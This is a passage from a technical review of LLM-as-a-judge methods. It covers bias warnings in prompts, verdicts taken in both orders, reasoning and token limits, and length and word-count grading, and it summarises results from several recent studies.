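|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 78.8 | 84.4 | 80.8 | 84.4 |
| Confidence | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Bandwagon | 95.4 | 97.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Sentiment | 86.4 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| Verbosity | 94.0 | 98.6 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Formatting | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Position | 87.4 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 90.2 |

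The researchers call a review that doesn't name the bias "nearly as effective" as one that does. That fits the results for position and sentiment, where the unnamed version did slightly better. But it hardly improved results for verbosity, and it gained only 2 points on authority, compared with 5.6 when the review named the bias. Across all seven biases, the average gain was 1.8 points without naming the bias, 3.1 with it named, and 2.1 with every bias listed. This supports the idea that a general request leaves out something useful. However, the request came during a review, so the results don't show what "be objective" does in the first prompt.

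### When a warning goes too far

The test sets of Yin and colleagues can't reveal some kinds of overcorrection. In every authority item, the answer with citations is wrong, so a judge that had become biased against citations and always rejected cited answers would score 100%. In ordinary use, the cited answer is often the better one. The authority warning also reminded the judge not to penalise answers for lacking citations or sounding unsure, a description that fits the right answers in the test fairly closely.

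In the paper's appendix, the standard pairwise prompt puts factual correctness first, while the prompts that warn about position and bandwagon bias put following the instruction first. Some of the change in those two biases may therefore come from the new criterion rather than the warning. Most of the test sets also use factual or mathematical questions with known answers. Judges of stories or advice have no correct answer to rely on once they ignore the presentation, and nobody has yet shown that the gains carry over to such tasks.

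Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested directly whether warnings can make judging worse. They gave judges pairs of answers to factual questions, one plain and one with citations, and allowed ties. In 100 close pairs, the plain answer was slightly more specific, but human annotators mostly saw no difference. In another 100 pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion but the cited one left out a step in the evidence. Two annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 of these.

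When given no warning, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 50.5% of its verdicts on the close pairs, DeepSeek V4 Flash in 24.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10%. One line asking the judges not to prefer an answer merely because it looked cited reduced all three figures to zero. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that favoured the better answer on the pairs with a real difference, as the wording became more forceful.

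| Instruction about citations | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Don't prefer an answer merely for looking cited | 100 | 97.5 | 96.5 |
| Ignore citation format, length and polish by themselves | 99 | 91 | 82.5 |
| Judge correctness first, then use the quality of support to break ties | 99 | 71.5 | 79 |
| Call a tie if both final answers are correct | 2 | 11 | 15 |

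The mildest warning removed the bias with almost no side effects. Stronger warnings brought no further improvement on the close pairs and made two of the judges worse at detecting real differences. Nearly all of the correct verdicts these two judges lost became ties, so they had not gone back to preferring citations. With the second-strongest wording, Claude called a tie in 28.5% of its verdicts, even though the prompt explicitly allowed it to choose the better-supported answer.

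The collapse in the last row came from the instruction, which required a tie when answers differed only in things like citations, style or the detail of their support. The rule mattered more than its phrasing. In a smaller test on financial questions, Claude's figure stayed between 91% and 95% when two of the intermediate instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. A version that required a tie whenever the final answers matched produced only ties.

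Zhao and colleagues also tried removing the citations instead of asking the judge to ignore them. A first call reduced both answers to a fixed list of claims, reasoning steps and gaps in support, without source names or formatting, and a second call compared the two lists. The three judges then chose the better answer in 97% to 100% of verdicts. The method cost more than five times as much as a single call. Because the first call recorded gaps in support, it may already have done part of the judging.

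### Warning the judge about position

Unlike citations, a preference for one position isn't visible in the text. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, James Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in AI, tested judges on pairs of responses under different labels and prompts. The models, which date from 2025 or earlier, chose "Response B" about 61% of the time overall. When the responses were labelled (A) and (B), telling the models to "avoid any position biases" increased their preference for the second option by more than 5 percentage points.

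Under other labels, the same kind of instruction had different effects. In one set-up that had been more balanced without it, the judge chose option A only 26.6% of the time once it was added. These figures are hard to weigh because Padolsey doesn't give the number of trials for each or a repeat baseline, and picks out the most notable cases. They do show that such an instruction can make a judge's choices less balanced.

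One possible reason is that models have learned to associate position bias with favouring the first option. Yin and colleagues defined the bias that way in their position warning, and asked a judge leaning towards the first answer to reconsider whether the second might be better. A judge that leans towards the second answer would then correct for a bias towards the first that it doesn't have. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it is a reason to measure the direction of the bias before writing a warning that assumes one.

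### Showing both orders

Software can also correct position bias without relying on the judge to follow an instruction. It combines the verdicts from the two orders that researchers already use to test for the bias. A text wins if both runs favour it, and the result is a tie if they disagree.

Suppose a judge compares ten answers from system X with ten from system Y. The numbers here are invented.

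| Number of pairs | Choice with X first | Choice with Y first | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | X | X wins |
| 3 | X | Y | tie |
| 3 | Y | Y | Y wins |

If X always came first, it would win seven of the ten comparisons. When each pair is judged in both orders, X wins four, Y wins three and three are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives X 5.5 points and Y 4.5, so most of X's lead came from being first.

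Averaging the judge's preference over both orders cancels the position bias, whatever its size or direction. Let d be the judge's preference for X over Y based on quality, and let b be the extra preference it gives the first text, which is negative if it favours the second. The judge's overall preference for X is d + b when X comes first and d − b when Y does, so the average is d. Warning the judge about the bias is an attempt to bring b to zero without knowing its value.

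Even after the position warning, the three judges in the study by Yin and colleagues changed their verdicts on 14% to 16% of pairs when the order was reversed. Running both orders identifies these pairs, though some of the disagreement may come from the judge's randomness. The main drawback is that every comparison takes two calls. The method also doesn't help with pointwise grading or correct other biases, since a judge that prefers invented citations will prefer them in both orders.

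### Swapping compared with other remedies

*Judging the Judges* compares swapping with several other strategies on five judges. The runs date from April to June 2025, so the results may not hold for current models. The paper labels its strategies as follows.

| Label | Strategy |
|---|---|
| B0 | A minimal prompt, used as the baseline |
| S1 | Both orders, with a tie if the verdicts disagree |
| S2 | Three runs of one judge at different temperatures, with a majority vote |
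| S3 | A panel of judges from different model families |
| S4 | A rubric with five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5 |
| S5 | Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict |
| S6 | A reference answer to guide the judge |
| S7 | A fuller combination of strategies |
| S8 | Rubric and reasoning in one prompt, run in both orders |

None of the strategies is a simple request to be impartial. The main results cover B0, S1, S4, S5 and S8. They come from 400 MT-Bench comparisons with human verdicts and 200 LLMBar pairs, in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The table leaves out the rubric and gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human or correct verdict.

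| Judge | MT-Bench: baseline | swap | reasoning | combined | LLMBar: baseline | swap | reasoning | combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
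| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, five gains are statistically significant when tested individually: the combined strategy for Claude, Gemini Flash and Llama, reasoning for Claude, and swapping for Gemini Flash. But with 20 comparisons, some would look significant by chance, so the paper also applies a correction that requires stronger evidence.

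The paper reports in some places that three gains remain significant after the correction and in others that two do. Its p-values show that the number depends on the test. In the main regression analysis, the three are the gains from the combined strategy for Claude and Gemini Flash and the gain from reasoning for Claude. In a separate test, which counts the items that only one of two strategies got right, just the two gains from the combined strategy remain significant. The rubric alone made no significant difference on MT-Bench.

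Swapping lowered every judge's accuracy on LLMBar, and the drops for Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and Llama remain significant after the correction. This is largely because of how the benchmark scores ties. A tie always counts as wrong on LLMBar, but it can be right on MT-Bench, where human graders called 24% of the pairs a tie. A swapped comparison on LLMBar is therefore right only if the judge chooses correctly in both orders. Apart from random variation, a judge can't do that more often than it chooses correctly in one order.

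A judge might be right on 80 of 100 pairs in each order, but on only 70 in both. It would then be wrong in both orders on ten pairs and right in only one order on the other 20. If swapping turns those 20 into ties, accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, but 87.5% of the remaining verdicts are correct. Swapping therefore helps if a person can review the ties or if each counts as half a win, but hurts if the task needs a winner every time.

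Reasoning before the verdict seems the better choice when one answer is clearly right. It raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar by 13 points, a significant gain, and didn't lower any judge's score on either benchmark.

These remedies can also affect biases they weren't meant to address. *Judging the Judges* measured verbosity bias on 50 pairs in which the longer answer was mostly filler. The score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. With the baseline prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models scored between +0.24 and +0.44, GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude scored −0.12. The combined strategy, which improved Claude's agreement with people more than any other strategy, moved GPT-4o to +0.28 and Claude to +0.14. Claude's slight preference for shorter answers thus became a slight preference for longer ones, although with only 50 pairs either preference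 could be chance.

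## Limiting how much the judge may write

Some remedies for bias, such as self-review, may work partly because the judge reasons more before giving a verdict. Limiting the judge's length leaves less room for that reasoning. Prompt writers still have good reasons to set a limit, since every token a judge writes adds time and expense, and software can easily read a one-word verdict. They can limit length in four ways.

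| Control | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Stated word limit | shortens the explanation, if the judge complies |
| Token cap | can cut the reply off before the score |
| Order of score and explanation | determines whether the explanation exists when the judge picks the score |
| Reasoning budget | changes how much reasoning comes before the visible reply |

### Why the order matters

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and what it has written so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. The score is one of these tokens, so its probability depends only on the text before it.

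Let x be the full input, r the explanation and s the score. A judge that explains first draws r from P(r | x) and then s from P(s | x, r). If the explanation points out an arithmetic error, a low score becomes more likely. A judge that scores first draws s from P(s | x) and then r from P(r | x, s), so its explanation depends on the score and will tend to justify it. Cutting that explanation from 200 words to 20 can't change the score, because the judge has already written it.

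"Give a score, then justify it" could produce different scores from "give a score", even though the justification comes last, because the request for a justification is part of the prompt x. A judge can also write "Correct", find a mistake while explaining, and end with "Incorrect". If the software records the last verdict in the reply, the explanation has changed the result.

Many current models reason at length before their visible reply, often where users can't see it. When such a model gives its score before its explanation, it has already reasoned before scoring. Banning the explanation doesn't remove that reasoning, so the reasoning budget probably matters more than the visible format.

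### One-word verdicts and step-by-step judging

The study of small judges by Laddha and colleagues also compared two limits on the length of the judge's reply. With a cap of 10 tokens, the judge answered "correct" or "incorrect", while with a cap of 8,192 it explained its reasoning before giving the verdict. As in the tests of strict and lenient roles described earlier, the judge could see the correct answer.

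Thirteen judges were tested with both one-word verdicts and step-by-step judging. Eight were more accurate on mathematics when they gave one-word verdicts, and eight were more accurate on general reasoning when they judged step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on three of the eight question sets. GSM-Plus contains altered school arithmetic problems, HellaSwag asks how a description of an everyday activity continues, and WinoGrande asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

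| Judge | GSM-Plus: one word | GSM-Plus: step by step | HellaSwag: one word | HellaSwag: step by step | WinoGrande: one word | WinoGrande: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 97.0 | 90.3 | 79.5 | 79.2 | 93.9 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.2 | 91.6 | 79.4 | 79.7 | 93.2 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.7 | 91.6 | 76.6 | 79.4 | 71.4 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.2 | 94.5 | 55.4 | 75.7 | 64.4 | 85.4 |
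| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.4 | 89.7 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 91.6 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.6 | 67.5 | 46.2 | 60.6 | 48.6 | 70.5 |

Laddha and colleagues argue that a mathematical answer only has to match a number, whereas resolving a pronoun takes several steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because the judge already had the right answer on WinoGrande too. They suggest that the losses in mathematics occur because a judge reasoning at length follows the student's plausible steps and accepts the wrong answer.

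The overall averages overstate how well one-word verdicts work for most purposes. Phi-4 was 2.4 percentage points less accurate when it reasoned step by step than when it gave one-word verdicts, but 2.2 of those points come from GSM-Plus, which supplies about a third of all the questions and involves checking arithmetic answers against a key.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the token cap, because the prompt also changed from requesting one word to requesting reasoning. For the Qwen3 judges, the higher-cap condition also turned on hidden reasoning and raised the temperature from zero to 0.6. The experiment tested no caps between 10 and 8,192 tokens, so it can't show whether 100 would have been enough.

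### How an explanation can hide a slight preference

Most software records only the score the judge writes. But the judge assigns a probability to every score on the scale, and those probabilities can reveal a preference that the written score doesn't show. The numbers below are invented.

| | Chance of 6 | Chance of 7 | Chance of 8 | Most likely score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A, no explanation | 10% | 50% | 40% | 7 | 7.3 |
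| Text B, no explanation | 40% | 50% | 10% | 7 | 6.7 |
| Text A, after an explanation | 0% | 100% | 0% | 7 | 7.0 |
| Text B, after an explanation | 0% | 100% | 0% | 7 | 7.0 |

When the judge writes no explanation, its most likely score is the same for both texts, but its average score is higher for text A. An explanation can commit the judge to one reading of the text. If it ends with "a solid answer with minor gaps", a 7 becomes almost certain, and the averages no longer favour A. This narrowing of the range of likely scores is called sharpening.

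*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared scoring with and without a brief explanation first, using four judges that are now dated: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2, a small model trained for grading. The judges scored pairs of responses from 1 to 9, seeing the two responses either together or in separate prompts. A judge earned a point if it gave the higher score to the response that people preferred, and half a point for a tie.

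With average scores, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 cases (four judges, two ways of scoring and five sets of responses). With the most likely score, it gave better results in 26 cases and equal results in two, but the gains were smaller. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences, dropping the explanation from pointwise grading raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with average scores and 1.4 with the most likely score. Much of the difference is probably because writing an explanation narrows the spread of the judge's scores. GPT-4o's scores had a typical standard deviation of 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation and 0.3 with one.

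Dropping the explanation helped small judges far more than GPT-4o. In pointwise grading on RewardBench, it raised the small judges' accuracy by 6.6 to 10.6 points when the researchers used average scores, but GPT-4o's by only 0.6. It usually didn't help when a judge had to name the better response instead of scoring both. On MT-Bench, Prometheus's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o was a partial exception, with its accuracy on RewardBench rising from 88.6% to 90.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that direct comparison is more demanding for a weak judge, so the judge gains more from reasoning than it loses when reasoning removes the spread in its scores.

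Anyone who records a single written score gets little of this benefit. Averaging over possible scores requires the model's token probabilities, which some providers don't supply. Running the judge several times with different explanations and averaging the results should restore some of the spread, but it takes far more computation than a single short reply.

### Consistency without an explanation

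In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a related change on 13 judges. Their benchmark, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. Each judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, and a pair counts as unstable if the two verdicts conflict. Easy pairs come from six models of very different ability, while hard pairs come from a single model and are close in quality.

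The standard prompt, from MT-Bench, asks for an explanation before the verdict. The researchers then asked for the verdict alone. The table shows the percentage of unstable pairs for seven of the judges.

| Judge | Easy: with explanation | Easy: verdict only | Hard: with explanation | Hard: verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
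| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

On easy pairs, ten of the 13 judges became less stable when they didn't write an explanation. On hard pairs, seven became less stable and six more stable. Feng and colleagues say that removing the explanation hurts weaker judges on hard pairs while some of the strongest hold steady. Llama and Flash-Lite fit this pattern, but weakness alone is a poor predictor of the effect, since GPT-4o mini improved considerably and Qwen3-4B, the smallest open model in the test, barely changed.

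Most of these changes are too large to be chance. When the researchers repeated the test ten times with two Qwen3 judges, the overall rate of unstable pairs had a standard deviation below 0.3 percentage points. Hidden reasoning is a more serious complication than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, probably kept reasoning even when the prompt asked only for the verdict, which may be why its results hardly changed.

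Stable verdicts can still be inaccurate. Among the 13 judges, those with less coherent preferences made more errors on questions with known answers, but this comparison between models doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 became more accurate when it stopped explaining.

### The same judge with and without reasoning

Some models let the user turn hidden reasoning on or off, which allows a cleaner comparison than one between two different models. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this with three small Qwen3 judges on RewardBench in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They kept the prompt the same and showed each pair in both orders. The table gives accuracy in percent.

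| Judge | Chat: off | Chat: on | Hard chat: off | Hard chat: on | Safety: off | Safety: on | Maths and code: off | Maths and code: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0 | 83.0 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 47.8 | 48.1 | 51.5 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 | 93.0 | 46.6 | 60.1 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 65.8 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 | 96.1 | 60.1 | 78.8 | 84.2 | 87.7 | 77.1 | 96.1 |

Reasoning added about 20 points on mathematics and code for all three judges. It did little for safety, where the judge mainly has to know the policy. A detailed rubric raised Qwen3-4B's safety accuracy to 95.3% without reasoning. Even with reasoning, the smallest judge stayed below 50% on hard chat questions and safety.

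Reasoning also made Qwen3-4B's judgments more consistent. When the answers swapped places, consistency rose from 83.4% to 91.3%, and when the worse answer was padded, it rose from 73.9% to 83.5%. Turning reasoning off to save money may therefore increase position and verbosity bias.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning again helped most in mathematics and coding, but brought small gains or losses in safety and factual knowledge. Across all tasks, it raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the smallest judge, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the middle one and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the largest. With reasoning, the two larger judges used about six times as many tokens, and the smallest used 19 times as many. Jayarao and colleagues report a much smaller increase for Qwen3-4B, to at most 2.5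 times, but they counted total computation instead of tokens.

Individual cases in the study suggest why the benefit varies. One problem required counting how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The answer is 8, because 49 contributes two sevens. Without reasoning, the judge chose a more detailed solution that missed the extra seven, but with reasoning it did the calculation and chose correctly. When one response said that iron oxide makes Mars look red and the other said copper oxide, the judge chose correctly with or without reasoning. On a medical question about testing vibration sense, the judge chose correctly without reasoning, but when it reasoned, it brought in side issues and picked the wrong response.

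The "non-reasoning" judges in this study still wrote a short explanation, as their prompt asked. The reasoning prompt asked for "an explanation", without the word "short". The results therefore compare brief written reasoning with much longer reasoning, and don't show how a judge would grade if it wrote nothing before its verdict.

Reasoning helps only on some texts, but the judges Zhang and colleagues tested were poor at deciding when to use it. Asked whether each pair needed careful reasoning, they answered "yes" more than 99% of the time. A small separate model trained to make the choice worked better. In a test pairing a standard Llama judge with a version trained to reason, using the reasoning judge selectively gave 80.9% accuracy at 2.9 times the cost of the standard judge, compared with 79.9% at 4.1 times the cost when it was used for everything.

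### When extra reasoning stops helping

Turning reasoning on can help a lot, but a larger budget may not keep helping. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had judges grade 200 attempts at olympiad problems. Each judge received a reference solution and returned a score that counted as a pass or a fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human decision on 84.0% of the proofs at both its default and high reasoning settings. The high setting cost $28.61, about four times the default's $7.07, presumably because the model reasoned for longer.

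That result doesn't prove the extra reasoning was useless, because Gemini ran only once at each setting, and with 200 proofs the margin of error on either figure is about five points. But the other measures show no gain. Between the default setting and the high one, kappa went from 0.655 to 0.645, and the rank correlation with the human scores went from 0.714 to 0.704.

By contrast, Grayzel reports that on the same task reasoning effort had a large effect on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that costs about a hundredth as much per proof as Claude Opus 4.7. At its highest setting, GPT-OSS agreed with the human decisions on 85.1% of the proofs, averaged over four runs, which was about as often as the expensive judges did. Lowering the reasoning budget to save money might therefore work with Gemini but make the grades much worse with GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS also improved on SAGE as its effort rose from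 low to high, although Feng and colleagues describe the benefit of deeper reasoning as minor.

The content of a judge's writing can matter more than its length. In SAGE, each judge's verdicts became more stable when it first wrote one set of criteria per question and then applied that set to every pair of answers, with instability falling by 16.1%.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a stronger example in medicine. They edited notes of clinical consultations to remove a fact that the transcript established, then asked judges to find the flaw. When a note contained an added or altered fact, the eight judge designs scored it below the intact version 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they scored it lower only 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance.

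Changes in wording made the judges flag notes more or less often, but didn't make them usefully better at telling flawed notes from complete ones. They improved when told to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. With these instructions in a single prompt, they caught 36.9% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the improvement to the list itself and the rest to the separate check of each fact.

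Tight length limits could easily interfere with this method. The consultations averaged roughly 25 to 33 core facts each, depending on their source. A judge limited to a 50-word explanation cannot list them all, let alone check them, unless it does so in hidden reasoning.

### When the cap removes the verdict

A token cap can seem to change a judge's accuracy when all it has done is cut off some replies. In an invented example, a judge with no cap would be right on 80 of 100 texts. A cap then cuts off its replies on the 20 hardest texts, where it would have been right on ten. If only the finished replies are scored, the judge is right on 70 of 80, and its accuracy appears to rise from 80% to 87.5%.

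| What the software does with a missing verdict | Correct verdicts | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, so nothing is missing | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Counts it as an error | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| Leaves it out | 70 of 80 | 87.5% |

The same cap can look harmful or helpful depending on how the software handles missing scores. If it records them as zero, the cap lowers the average grade, which can make the judge seem stricter.

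Reasoning models are especially vulnerable to a tight cap, because their hidden reasoning can count towards it. Phi-4-Reasoning, one of the models Laddha and colleagues tested, was right 88.2% of the time with 8,192 tokens. With only 10, it would run out before reaching a verdict, and its accuracy would be close to zero because the study counts unreadable verdicts as errors. The researchers rightly left it out of the comparison. DeepSeek-R1 had the same problem in the first version of JudgeSense.

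The share of replies with a readable verdict shows whether missing verdicts could explain a result. The smallest Llama judge in the study was right 43.2% of the time when it answered in one word and 65.5% when it worked step by step. Its verdicts were readable in 94.0% and 97.4% of replies, respectively. Dividing accuracy by these shares gives 45.9% and 67.3%. The gap hardly changes, so missing verdicts don't explain it. This check can still mislead if the missing verdicts are mainly for hard texts, as in the invented example.

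A cut-off reply may also yield a verdict that the judge never gave. If no clear verdict appears, the software that Laddha and colleagues used looks for the last "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. A reply that stops after "the student's first step is correct" would then count as a verdict of "correct", and the error would not lower the share of readable verdicts.

When this kind of error occurs, many replies will be exactly the maximum length, and most model providers report when a reply stopped because it reached the cap. Other replies will end mid-sentence or lack the required verdict format. Software should accept a verdict only in that format and record everything else as missing. If the missing verdicts are concentrated on long or difficult texts, the cap is probably affecting the comparison.

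The simplest remedy is to raise the cap and rerun the affected texts. In Grayzel's study, fewer than 2% of calls failed to return a readable score on the first attempt, some because the reasoning had exceeded a cap of 32,000 tokens. Grayzel reran those calls until every proof had a score. Putting the score before the explanation also keeps the cap from cutting off the score, but the explanation can then no longer inform it, and hidden reasoning can still use up the token limit.

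### Asking for at most 50 words

None of these studies tested a stated limit such as "explain your decision in at most 50 words", which falls between the conditions they compared. Wang and colleagues and Feng and colleagues compared an explanation with none, and Laddha and colleagues compared one word with open-ended reasoning. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing a request for brevity, but they also turned on hidden reasoning when they dropped the word "short". The studies therefore don't show how much a 50-word limit would reduce accuracy.

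A length limit is most likely to affect grades when the judge has no hidden reasoning and explains before it scores, because the limit leaves it less room to check the work. Tasks like verifying a proof or a calculation are the most likely to suffer. A judge may still catch the decisive error in a 50-word explanation, so the losses from one-word verdicts are not a reliable estimate of the loss from a short explanation. If the judge reasons privately first, the limit applies only to the visible reply and will probably matter less.

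The judge may also ignore the limit, so researchers should count the words in its replies. If the explanations are no shorter than without the limit, a change in the scores must come from the wording of the request or from chance.

Four prompts would separate these possibilities: score first or explanation first, each with and without the limit. If the limit changes scores only when the explanation comes first, the shorter explanation is the likely cause. If it changes them just as much when the score comes first, the request itself is affecting the judge, because the judge picks the score before writing the explanation.

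## Grading texts of different lengths or with a word limit

A long text often deserves a higher grade than a short one. An essay that explains three causes of a war needs more words than an essay that explains one, and a judge that rewards the extra causes isn't biased. But a judge with verbosity bias also rewards words that add nothing. In both cases longer texts get higher grades, so that pattern alone can't show whether the judge is biased.

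*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the retailer Gap in which 194 pairs of employees wrote a one-page plan with an AI tool. Half the pairs worked as they liked and half followed a set procedure. GPT-4o-mini graded the plans, with points for the opportunities and risks they identified, and gave lower grades to the pairs that followed the procedure. Because the grades were sensitive to document length, the researchers planned to separate the part of the procedure's effect on grades that was due to word count from the rest. That separation can't settle whether the judge was biased, since a plan that covers fewer risks is both shorter and worse.

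If the right answers are known, a researcher can measure the bias more directly. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is right. A judge with accuracies of 90% and 70% therefore has a length bias of 0.20. The paper also shows how a test set can hide a related bias, towards answers that contain more information. When the more informative answer was worse in 32% of a test set's pairs, judges of answers about images were right more than 65% of the time. When it was worse in half of the pairs, they did only slightly better than guessing.

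Longer texts don't always get higher grades. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between length and score was at most 0.15, and answers with the top score were shorter than answers scored one point lower. Length can also make a text harder to grade accurately, depending on the task. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four judges on six datasets and found that accuracy generally fell as texts got longer on three of the datasets.

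### Three different instructions

A prompt writer worried about length can tell the judge to ignore it, to prefer concise texts, or to enforce a word limit. These instructions can produce different grades for the same texts. Suppose three answers explain how to reset a router. Answer P is complete in 120 words. Answer Q has the same content but repeats itself and takes 145 words. Answer R takes 180 words because it adds a useful warning about losing saved settings.

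| Instruction | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Ignore length | R is best, and P and Q are equal |
| Prefer concision | P beats Q; R beats P only if the warning is worth 60 more words |
| Enforce a limit of 150 words | P and Q pass, and R fails |

A prompt that includes both "ignore length" and "reward concise answers" contradicts itself. A word limit is also a poor substitute for a preference for concision, because a repetitive text can still be within the limit.

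*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests judges on individual requirements, classes concision as a matter of style, like politeness, and word counts as numeric. A judge can check a word limit just by counting, but has to understand what the reader needs to assess concision.

### How judges grade brevity

Language models can grade brevity far more leniently than people. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, asked 12 people with a software background to pass or fail 24 explanations of program failures on several criteria, including brevity. Three models graded the same explanations. The people gave a pass for brevity 58.3% of the time, compared with an average of 90.3% for the models.

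| Judge | Passed on brevity | Agreement with individual human verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 83.7% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.8% | 57.3% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 99.3% | 57.6% |
| A rule that passes everything | 100% | 58.3% |

The last row, which follows from the human pass rate, shows that the judges' verdicts were almost useless for predicting the human ones. GPT-5-mini had written the explanations, but it was the strictest of the three judges, so favouring its own work can't explain the result.

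The human raters also disagreed with one another about brevity, which they rated the hardest of the four criteria to apply (2.82 out of 5 for difficulty). They were not unanimous on any of the 24 explanations, and on average 66.7% of them gave the more common verdict. A judge that gives each explanation a fixed verdict can't agree with individual raters more often than that, so the judges could improve by only about 8 percentage points.

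Part of the trouble is probably that "brief" is too vague a criterion without a stated reader and purpose. A more usable version might be "Fail the explanation if a developer could delete a sentence without losing the cause of the failure or the next step." People would still disagree about some sentences, but they would be looking for the same fault.

### Can a judge check a word limit?

A word limit removes the ambiguity, but models are unreliable at counting words, partly because they process text as tokens. In one example from *The Metanym Game* (2026), five judges put the length of the same text at between 79 and 120 words. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated about 120 and found the text comparable in length to the reference texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted 79 and marked it down for being shorter.

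Miscounting also occurs with very short texts. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted the items in lists of common words at most 25% of the time at three of the lengths tested. A simple statistical model could usually recover the correct count from Qwen's internal activity, so the count was often present even though Qwen's answers didn't reflect it.

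The best evidence for using code comes from *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested ways of checking whether 820 texts followed their instructions. The instructions covered ten types of requirement, including word counts, and 429 of the texts broke at least one instruction. All the methods below used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

| Method | Faulty texts wrongly passed |
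|---|---|
| The judge checks the whole instruction at once | 347 of 429 |
| The judge checks each requirement, and software combines the verdicts | 81 of 429 |
| The same, but code checks whatever it can | 23 of 429 |

Splitting up the instruction and combining the verdicts in software produced most of the improvement, but code removed nearly three quarters of the remaining errors. Su and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting.

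Newer judges may do better. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges generally handled numerical requirements better than those about style or social situation. But even the best judge tested, Gemini 3 Pro, was worse than people at detecting broken requirements of all kinds. Lee and colleagues found that judges labelled partly met requirements as fully met more often than as partly met. A judge with the same tendency might pass a text that is a few words over the limit.

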